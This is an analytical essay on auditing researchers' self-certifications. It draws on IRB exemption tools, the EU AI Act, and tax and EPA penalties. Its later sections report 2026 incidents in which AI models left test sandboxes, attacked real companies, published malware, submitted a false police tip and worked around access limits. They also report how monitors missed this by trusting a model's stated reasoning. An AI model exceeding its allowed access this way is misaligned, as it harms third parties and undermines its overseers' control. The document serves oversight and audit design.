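Neither of New York's departments can easily distinguish a lie from a misread form, and a laboratory that suspends researchers will have the same difficulty. How much this matters depends on how often people make honest mistakes. The closest evidence comes from university researchers who study people, because some of them decide for themselves whether their work needs an ethics review.

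### The exemption tool that US regulators proposed

At American universities, an ethics committee called an institutional review board reviews research on human subjects. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule exempt some kinds of low-risk study, including many surveys and classroom experiments. The Office for Human Research Protections has said that investigators may decide whether their own study is exempt, as long as they decide correctly. But it has recommended that universities not let them make that decision, because of the potential conflict of interest.

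In September 2015, 16 federal departments and agencies proposed an online tool that would determine whether a study was exempt, based on an investigator's answers to questions about it. Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) describes the proposal and its outcome. Universities could treat the tool's result as a "safe harbor" if the answers were accurate. Without the tool, someone who knew the exemption categories well would have to decide. Universities would also have to record each exempt study's name, investigator and category. The agencies did not propose audits of these decisions, but they asked the public whether any were needed.

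About half of the roughly 280 comments were in favour, and a large majority of commenters said they could not properly judge a tool they had not seen. Supporters hoped for shorter waits. Some critics saw a conflict of interest or expected investigators to "game the system" with misleading answers. Others replied that investigators could already mislead a board in an ordinary application, and that a good tool could check some of the answers.

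Commenters also worried about honest mistakes. Some thought the categories were so nuanced that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with them. One organisation argued that investigators learn the rules by talking to ethics officers, and that a tool would make those conversations unnecessary.

The final rule of January 2017 left out the tool, although the agencies promised to keep exploring the idea. It also left out the duty to record exemptions, which may matter more to an auditor. Universities can still let investigators decide, but federal rules don't require them to keep a list that anyone could later sample.

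### A trial at ten universities

By then, a trial of such a tool was nearly complete. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions, ran the trial from 2014 to 2017 with 542 studies at 10 universities. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, investigators answered the tool's questions in under 15 minutes on average, and each university's IRB independently reviewed the same study.

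The tool set aside about 30% of the studies for closer review, mostly because they involved children, prisoners or a relationship such as teacher and student. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that investigators had trouble with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". That left 264 studies with a full result, and the tool's result matched the IRB's for about 214 (81%) of them.

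The association suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94%. It reaches that figure by excusing at least 10 cases in which a university applied stricter criteria than the federal ones, and up to 23 in which investigators misunderstood the categories. Excusing the 10 is fair, and raises agreement to about 85%. But an audit of self-certifications needs to count misunderstandings, so the better estimate of the error rate is about 15%. If the 120 flagged cases also count as errors, investigators failed to classify about 160 of 384 studies correctly, or 42%. The tool flagged those 120 automatically, which is a good argument for a form that rejects contradictory answers.

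The association's article gives no separate counts for disagreements that were overcautious and those that would have let a study avoid a review it needed. The causes it describes fit the second kind better. Some boards were stricter than the tool, and the tool did not screen well enough for sensitive information, such as reports of drug use, collected along with people's identities. A laboratory should report the two kinds of error separately, because a needless review wastes five days while a missed one may leave a connection open.

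The trial also gave investigators no reason to lie. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* told them that the tool's determination was unofficial and that they should paste a response code into their ordinary application. Nobody could start sooner by shading an answer, so the 15% is best read as a rate of honest error. (Some of it may be the boards' error, since they can misapply the rules too.)

At the same rate, the invented laboratory would have 750 false certifications a quarter instead of 100, and its 250 audits would identify about 30 instead of four. The laboratory should have a lower error rate for a statement like "the model has no internet access", which doesn't depend on a legal definition. "The safeguards are on" is closer to "human subjects", and an error rate of 2% could easily be too optimistic for it.

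The partnership responded by moving the tool's disqualifying questions to the beginning, so that in one demonstration an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project was ineligible. It also dropped the exemption categories that suited the tool less well, sent sensitive topics to the IRB, and explained confusing terms by contrasting them, such as "identifiable" with "private".

The University of Wisconsin-Madison did something similar with a self-certification form for staff who wanted to know whether a quality-improvement project counted as research. Submissions to the board fell by 30% in the first year and another 30% in the second, according to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017). A few people wrongly certified research projects as quality improvement, and other offices sent the projects back. The board then looked for the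 question that had confused people and improved it. These were only the mistakes that other offices noticed, so the real number could be much higher.

### Universities that check afterwards

Many universities do not let investigators decide whether their own studies are exempt. Under Northeastern University's *Guidance* (2022), the ethics office decides. University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* let researchers assess their own studies, but researchers cannot start a study until the compliance office confirms the result.

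Iowa State University comes closer to self-certification with audits. Researchers with simple, low-risk projects fill in a form of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and software certifies the exemption. Under the university's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024), they must also write a description of the study, which staff compare with the form. If the two conflict, the university revokes the certification. It may also monitor selected projects after they start, through a questionnaire and a meeting.

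The researcher fills in the form and writes the description, so neither is an independent record. Comparing them can still expose honest mistakes, because someone who misunderstands a multiple-choice question may describe the study accurately in their own words. Iowa State plans to reduce or end this comparison once it has confirmed that the form works. A laboratory could do the same but should keep checking a random sample, because people will misread the questions in new ways as experiments change.

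At the University of California, Irvine, researchers determine for themselves that a study is exempt, and the IRB returns eligible studies that they submit anyway. *The Exempt Self Determination Process at UCI* (2024) requires them to keep their documents for 10 years after the research ends and accept routine monitoring. *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* excludes some studies from self-determination, including those that use medical records, recruit children or prisoners, or take place abroad.

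UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) has similar exclusions but no procedure for checking afterwards. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021), which helps people decide whether a project is human-subjects research at all, normally tells them not to submit the completed form. This saves paperwork but leaves the university without a list of determinations from which to draw an audit sample.

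Neither Iowa State's guidance nor Irvine's gives an error rate. Irvine's researchers sign an assurance that their information is "accurate to the best of my knowledge", so a researcher who is honestly mistaken has signed a true statement.

A laboratory could ask researchers for two kinds of statement. The first would describe the experiment, for example "this job has no internet access", and would be false whenever the network log contradicted it. The second would describe what the researcher did, for example "I opened the sandbox configuration today and read the network settings". People seldom sign the second kind falsely by accident, and auditors can often check it against a file-access log. They could then distinguish a mistake from carelessness or deceit without guessing what the researcher was thinking.

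### Classifying AI systems under the EU AI Act

The definitions used to classify AI systems are at least as difficult as those in research ethics. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider's duties depend on its system's risk category. While legislators were still negotiating the text, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems used in companies. Its study, *AI Act* (2023), reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

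These were specialists with no product to get approved, so the 40% is little evidence of carelessness or dishonesty. appliedAI discusses the unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where the draft wording left the most doubt. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that a lack of detail in the descriptions also made some systems unclear. It notes that the 2023 work did not consider a filter, now in Article 6(3), that removes some systems from the high-risk category.

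A later study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 start-ups, or 11%. Of the others, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The final text of the Act may have made classification easier, but start-ups and large companies use different systems, so the fall from 40% to 11% does not reliably measure how much clearer the law became.

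Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied the people who would have to do this work. They built an online tool that led users through the final Act's questions and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Researchers watched the first 11 participants classify a real AI project of their own. The other 67 worked alone while software recorded how long they spent on each question and which explanations they opened. Participants struggled with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. The study was about what people need to classify correctly, so it doesn't give an error rate to compare with the universities' 15%.

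An unclear rule makes penalties unfair as well as ineffective. If two competent auditors can disagree about whether "safeguards on" covers a filter running at a lenient threshold, the researcher who signed that statement has not clearly done anything wrong. A laboratory could have a second auditor review every case that might lead to a penalty, without seeing the first auditor's conclusion. If the two disagree, the laboratory should rewrite the statement and not penalize the researcher.

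### Problems that the first auditors missed

Auditors can also be wrong in the researcher's favour. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary, and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

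If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department's sensitivity was about 6%. If only half were real, it was about 12%. At 6% sensitivity, the invented laboratory, which audits 5% of its experiments, would have a detection probability of 0.3%. Auditing every experiment would raise that only to 6%, less than half the probability needed for the 40-day penalty to deter a five-day gain.

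The 6% figure comes from one small set of reviews, and "potential" problems may disappear on closer inspection, so it should not be taken as typical. The department missed problems for ordinary reasons that could recur elsewhere. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though either would have taken little effort. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

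The 32 reviews also covered only employers that had published an audit. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that employers have broad discretion over whether the law applies to them, and that some claim their tools fall outside its definition. The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. An employer that wrongly exempted itself was therefore very unlikely to face a review, however good the reviewers were.

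A laboratory that found false certifications at this rate could not reasonably claim that its researchers were honest. It would also need to consider the other 16 when deciding how to punish the one person it caught. It could roughly estimate how many others there were by reviewing a random sample of passed certifications a second time.

### How the law separates error from deceit

The US Internal Revenue Code has one of the clearest schedules of penalties. A taxpayer who underpays through negligence owes the tax plus a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. For fraud, the penalty is 75%, and the IRS has to prove intent by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than in most civil cases. A taxpayer who acted in good faith and had reasonable cause for the mistake does not owe the 20% penalty. A taxpayer who files a corrected return before the IRS makes contact about an audit generally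 avoids it too, unless the original return was fraudulent.

On $1,000 of unpaid tax, the penalties are $200 and $750. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would gain from fraud unless the chance of being caught was at least 57% (1,000 ÷ 1,750). Ordinary audit rates are far lower, so these penalties alone can't explain why most people pay. Employers' wage reports, the risk of prosecution and honesty are presumably a large part of the reason.

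The Earned Income Tax Credit's penalties are closer to suspending a researcher. After the IRS denies a claim for anything more than an arithmetic or clerical error, the claimant has to show that they are eligible before receiving the credit again. Reckless or intentional disregard of the rules brings a two-year ban, and fraud brings a ten-year ban. The requirement to show eligibility is especially useful for a laboratory, because it makes someone prove that their next certification is true instead of just signing it, which is little burden for an honest person.

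The US Environmental Protection Agency mainly rewards disclosure. Under its 2000 audit policy, a company can avoid all of the penalty based on a violation's seriousness if it finds the violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, that part of the penalty is cut by 75%. The company must come forward before regulators would have found the problem anyway. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

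The EPA can still recover what a company gained by not complying, so one that reports itself faces something close to the reduced penalty that deterrence theory recommends.

The EU AI Act has the closest legal parallel to a false self-certification, because providers classify their own systems. Article 6 treats systems for listed uses, such as hiring, as high-risk, but a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. The text adopted in 2024 requires the provider to document its conclusion before selling the system and, under Article 49, to register the system in an EU database. Article 80 lets national authorities use the database to choose systems to check.

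If an authority finds that a system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies). Authorities setting a fine also consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and whether the provider reported it.

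| Law | Honest mistake | Carelessness | Deceit | Reported voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax | Pay the tax; no penalty with reasonable cause | 20% penalty | 75% penalty | Usually no penalty for mistakes or negligence |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Show eligibility before the next credit | Two-year ban if reckless | Ten-year ban | No separate rule |
| EPA audit policy | Same reductions as for carelessness | Reductions only for disclosed violations | Individuals may still face prosecution | Penalty for seriousness falls by 75% or 100% |
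| EU AI Act, wrong classification | Comply by a deadline | Comply by a deadline; negligence affects any fine | Fine under Article 99 | Affects the size of any fine |

No one has yet seen how European authorities will prove that a provider meant to circumvent the rules. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission was still explaining which systems count as high-risk that year, in draft guidance that gave examples from various sectors and was open for comment until June 23, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026). Publishing examples before imposing fines makes sense, and a laboratory can publish its own in a week.

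### A graded scale for researchers

A laboratory could combine these ideas in five responses:

| What auditors find | Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any false certification | Correct the record: fix the fault, amend the certification and give the experiment the review it missed | The records contradict the statement |
| Several people misread a statement, or two auditors disagree about it | Clarify the rule: rewrite it, add examples and penalise nobody who relied on the old wording | The disagreement itself |
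| A false statement about a serious risk, or a team's second false certification in a year | Look-back review of the team's earlier certifications | The same as for correcting the record |
| A researcher skipped a check they had signed for, or repeated a mistake after a correction | Loss of self-certification for the next four experiments | File-access logs or the earlier correction |
| A researcher knew that the statement was false | Discipline, and loss of self-certification for at least 18 experiments | Clear evidence of knowledge, judged by somebody outside the audit team |

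More than one response can apply to the same case. Correction applies in every case, because an open connection is equally dangerous no matter who left it open. Correction also reduces what a team gains from a false certification, since the team can't use the results until the review is complete.

A look-back review is meant to find other experiments with the same fault. It should not imply blame, because an honest researcher who copied a bad template may have more such experiments than one who lied. If each of the usual four findings a quarter led to a review of eight earlier experiments, that would add 32 audits to the laboratory's 250.

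The fourth response is necessary because auditors will rarely be able to prove deceit. If they can prove it for three in ten of the deliberate false certifications they find, and only proven deceit leads to the 40-day penalty, the average penalty for a detected lie is 12 days. Deterring a lie that gains five days would then require a 42% chance of detection, which means auditing 52% of all experiments, or about 2,600 a quarter.

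A researcher loses 20 days if suspended from self-certification for four experiments, and 90 days if suspended for 18. If seven in ten detected liars receive the shorter suspension and three in ten the longer one, the average loss is 41 days, so about 780 audits are enough again. The tax code similarly has a moderate penalty for negligence, which doesn't require proof of fraud, and a much larger penalty that does.

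This calculation assumes that liars can't pass off a false statement as an honest mistake and so escape both suspensions. But someone might knowingly copy a faulty template and then blame the template. Auditors should therefore accept an innocent explanation when the records support it, and look more closely when the same person needs one twice. The signed statement about checking the configuration also helps, because a researcher who has signed it can't plausibly claim not to have seen the wrong setting.

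Proof of deceit could come from a message discussing how to avoid review, a connection opened by hand minutes after signing, or an experiment that the researcher relabelled as routine after reviewers refused it. A missing log justifies treating the certification as unsupported, but concluding that the researcher lied would require some sign that they had deleted the log.

Researchers also need a chance to answer before any suspension begins. Iowa State gives researchers 15 days to respond to questions, which seems long enough to find an old configuration file. The auditor who made the finding should not decide the penalty, partly because that auditor has a reason to defend the finding.

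Penalties for individual researchers should usually not depend on the damage done, because two people who misread the same setting were equally careless, even if only one of their models happened to find the open connection. It is usually better to use the potential harm to decide how quickly the laboratory repairs a fault and how far the look-back extends. Managers will be tempted to base the penalty on damage, and the EPA does something similar when it excludes violations that caused serious harm from its penalty reductions.

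### Whether penalties discourage reporting

The main objection to any such scale is that it will make people hide their mistakes. Suppose that 75 of the invented laboratory's 100 false certifications are honest mistakes, and that the people responsible later notice a third of them. If half of those people come forward, the laboratory learns of 12 or 13 false certifications each quarter, compared with four from its 250 audits. If a penalty stopped everyone from coming forward, the laboratory would lose about three times as much information as those audits provide.

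At 780 audits a quarter, the auditors also find 12 or 13, so the loss would roughly cancel out the programme's whole contribution to repair. The audits would still deter and measure. But reports often arrive sooner than audit findings, while there may be time to stop the run, and the person reporting usually knows what went wrong.

The objection is stronger against penalties for honest mistakes than against penalties for lies, since someone who knowingly certified falsely was unlikely to admit it anyway. The British taxpayers who improved after an audit did so even without a penalty, which suggests that a first mistake needs none. But New York's landlords suggest that removing every consequence would go too far, and a promise never to punish anyone would protect researchers who knowingly certify falsely and expect to be caught occasionally.

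The graded scale deals with this by not penalizing researchers who voluntarily report honest mistakes, including careless ones the first time. The researcher would correct the record and help find other affected experiments. As with the EPA, the offer should have a deadline, perhaps a week after the researcher discovers the problem, and should close each quarter before the auditors announce their sample. Researchers who confess to deliberate false certifications would still receive the reduced penalty.

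Besides fearing punishment, researchers may stay quiet about a mistake because reporting it could mean rerunning an experiment, admitting an embarrassing oversight to colleagues or delaying a paper. A promise of no suspension removes none of these deterrents, so a short reporting form and help with fixing the mistake might matter as much as leniency. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* quotes a remark that wrong answers don't seem intentional because "the definitions are hard to understand". Researchers who misunderstand a definition may not realise they have anything to report.

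A laboratory can test whether its penalties discourage people from reporting faults. When auditors trace a fault to a shared template, they can ask the people who used it whether they had noticed the problem earlier, with no penalty for saying yes. If several had noticed and none had reported it, the laboratory should ask why before adding more audits. They may have feared a suspension, or they may have been put off because the last person to report a fault spent two weeks filling in forms.

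## What AI developers found when they checked past experiments

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reviewed records of past experiments and found that they had been wrong about how some of them ran. They had assumed that a test was offline, that a training reward was computed without access to a model's reasoning, or that a filter was running. These were incident reviews rather than audits of self-certifications. No researcher had signed a statement for the reviewers to test, and nobody appears to have lied. The reviews therefore can't show whether audits deter false certification, but they do show how samples and full scans perform against honest mistakes in machine learning, which the evidence from tax and housing cannot.

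### Cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline

Until July 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. A transcript records the model's reasoning, its commands and their output. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin a fuller search two days later to check whether its own models had done anything similar.

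Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first results. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. They found signs of internet access on the first day, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, and in four of them Claude attacked the same company. The earliest incident dated from April, so the usual sampling had missed it for about three months. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

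In each run, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, the outside partner, had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments had been left online, and neither company knew.

The July search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it was in a hurry to disclose. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. This set contained the fourth incident, which happened in January, before the other three.

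Anthropic's July scan covered only the runs that it believed could reach the internet, so the probability of detecting an incident in any other run was zero. But the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which runs had access. A laboratory auditing the claim "the model has no internet access" should sample from every experiment, including those that everyone is sure were offline.

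An outside request for the files also helped. Having to hand over a complete set of transcripts exposed the gap in Anthropic's own list before METR had started its investigation.

### The odds of catching six runs in a sample

A 1% random sample of the 141,006 runs would have contained 1,410 transcripts and had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six runs. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample 39% of the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts. Even then, the reviewer would have needed to recognise the attack.

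The odds are this poor because the six runs are only those in which a model did damage. An audit of the statement about internet access would look for any run with an open connection, whether or not the model used it, and such runs are more common. If 300 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, a 1% sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The auditor would have to check the network configuration, because the transcript would look normal if the model never tried the connection.

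Open connections and similar faults seem to be more common than attacks. Anthropic later ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, so an audit that counted only harm would have recorded no failures in these evaluations.

Grouping the runs by who built the environment would have improved the odds further, because all four incidents happened in evaluations from the same partner. Suppose the runs came from 30 builders and auditors checked the network configuration of five runs from each. If one builder's environments were open in a third of its runs, five checks would find an open one 87% of the time. Auditors could then review all of that builder's other runs.

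If that builder had supplied 1% of all runs, 150 checks drawn at random from the whole list would have found an open connection only about 39% of the time. If it had supplied 10%, the checks would have found an open connection more than 99% of the time, so grouping mainly protects against faults at builders that supply few runs. The 1% and 10% figures are invented because Anthropic has not published each partner's share of its runs.

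Grouping runs by environment builder is sensible even before auditors know of any incidents, because a builder's configurations tend to share code and people. Grouping by model would have scattered the four incidents, which involved four different models. The builder's own records could also help to complete the list of runs. If a partner has hosted 9,000 runs and the laboratory can find only 8,000 transcripts, someone should look for the missing 1,000.

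Some transcripts also contained signs that auditors could use to score a run's risk. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times. In two of the other incidents, the model started attacking real companies after failing to reach or break into its intended target. Runs in which the task has become impossible are therefore good candidates for an audit. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they begin.

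### A scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. They included many evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, as well as reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks for reward. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
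2. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million.

The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. People could not have done this by hand, since the second stage alone would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. A 1% random sample of the whole collection would have contained 4.8 million transcripts, about half as many as Claude read, and would have had a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs involving an attack on somebody.

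A full scan covers everything on the list, so its detection probability equals its sensitivity. If the scan has two stages, their sensitivities multiply, so a first stage that flags 95% of serious incidents and a second that recognises 80% of those will together catch 76%.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one-in-16 chance of catching all four. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so the result probably overstates how well it works.

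Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage dismissed could still leave many incidents undetected. If auditors read 3,000 of the remaining 472 million transcripts and found nothing, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% contained an incident, which would still allow for up to 472,000 of them. Planting known cases would test the scan much better, especially if some were unlike the original four. For example, one could involve a model that sent data out through an internal service, leaving no web address in the transcript.

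A scan also depends on which transcripts the laboratory has kept. The January incident was discovered about seven months later, so a laboratory that deleted its transcripts after six months would not have found it.

The invented laboratory should use software to scan every experiment for faults that people can describe in advance, such as an outbound connection. A sample small enough for people to read would almost certainly miss incidents as rare as four in 481 million transcripts. Auditors can use their random sample to look for faults that nobody has described yet and to measure how common the more ordinary ones are.

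### When a monitor reads the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them reviews actions after the fact, using a Claude model instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. In the incident where Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, this monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted.

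When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The first version had the same flaw as an audit that checks a certification against the researcher's own notes.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. In the internal research model incident, the monitor flagged the transcript only because the model had written about the harm, and the commands and results did not trigger it. A laboratory could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would cost twice as much and produce more false alarms, but each version would have caught something the other missed.

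Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Human auditors could similarly guard against a persuasive story by reading the network log before the experiment's write-up.

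In July, after its first human-led review, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had described the targets in its reasoning as part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, since its only evidence was Claude's own account of them. By then it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and found that stronger signs that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5 unless they were unambiguous. An audit may need weeks to explain a model's behaviour, even if it can establish within a day that a connection was open.

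Other monitors did better. The classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was doing the exercise as intended. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. After the incidents, it built a monitor that blocks sandbox escapes in real time. This monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but it is not yet clear how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

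### Less serious cases in October

The large scan looked for incidents as bad as the first four. Anthropic found more once it also searched for milder ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data.
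- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the earlier ones and reports minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) covers the best-known case. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Philadelphia's police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

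Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such behaviour occurs in one run in a hundred or one in a million. The review was also unfinished, as Anthropic was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its own internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

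These cases show a limit of auditing signed statements. The widened review included tests in which Anthropic had deliberately switched on internet access to see how Claude handled real-world tasks. A researcher running such a test could have truthfully certified that the model had internet access, and an auditor with perfect logs would have agreed. The form would also have needed a statement about what the model could do with that access, such as "the model cannot submit forms on websites we do not own", which an auditor could test against the logs of outgoing requests.

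Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says the tools blocked every case it had described, but, as with the sandbox monitor, these were cases it already knew about.

### Checks by METR

So far, Anthropic has mostly investigated itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives an outside view, on behalf of METR, of the company's August 2026 assessment of whether its models might cause serious harm by pursuing the wrong goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples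 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a light review of one document, not an audit of the underlying records, so the reviewers could find gaps in what Anthropic had written but could not have discovered transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

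METR's separate investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents has a better chance of doing so. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. With this kind of access, outside auditors can compile their own list of experiments instead of accepting the company's.

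METR (2026) also checked its own past evaluations. It reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed account.

### Training runs that exposed the model's reasoning

A different fault affected how Anthropic trained several models. Developers try to keep a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought or CoT, away from the programs that set its reward. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its main finding, that about 8% of training episodes (each one attempt at one task) for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the reasoning to those programs. The same technical error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

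An earlier, unrelated error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6. It affected under 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training.

Redwood argues that somebody who inspected 100 random samples of exactly what the reward program received would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this. On average, eight of the 100 samples would have contained reasoning, and the chance that none would is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error is a different matter:

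| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 checks find it | The same, at 80% sensitivity | Checks needed for a 95% chance | The same, at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 36 | 46 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 70% | 199 | 249 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | about 30,000 | about 37,400 |

Redwood acknowledges that the rarer error would have been harder to find this way. It suggests aiming some audits at the parts of training that most influence the model, such as the end. If all the exposed episodes had fallen in the last 1% of training, one in 100 episodes there would have been affected. Checking 100 episodes from that part would have found the error 63% of the time, and checking 300 would have found it 95% of the time. Searching the whole run would have required 100 times as many checks for the same chance of finding the error, but targeting only helps this much if the auditors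 pick the right part.

The 100-check argument also depends on other conditions. Redwood's is that the inspector knows that exposed reasoning counts as a fault. Anthropic may not have made this clear, since its safety case did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning, and Redwood thinks that protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. An inspector who didn't know would have missed every case. One who had to look for 20 different faults in each sample, and spotted this one only a tenth of the time, would have had about a 55% chance of catching the 8% error in 100 checks.

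The samples also need to come from many environments. Whether the reward program can see the reasoning depends on how the environment was written, so the episodes from one environment will often be all correct or all faulty. If 8% of environments were faulty and the inspector took 20 episodes from each of five, the chance of including a faulty environment would be only 34%. A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes a passage that says the error occurred in tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. An inspector who took a few samples from every kind of task would probably have found it quickly.

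Such an audit might not have kept the error out of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because the developer might not have had a representative sample of episodes to inspect before the first full training run. Redwood argues that an audit of those two models could still have protected Mythos Preview. It estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch such errors somewhat reliably would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood calls its reconstruction of events inside Anthropic wild speculation, and its estimates may be too low because it already knew what the error was. Even ten times as much work, though, would cost little compared with training a leading model.

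### Testing the reward program automatically

Redwood also proposes an automated test that could run on any number of episodes. The test changes only the model's reasoning in a finished episode, then runs the reward program on it again. If the score changes by more than it does when the program scores an unchanged episode twice, the program must be receiving the reasoning.

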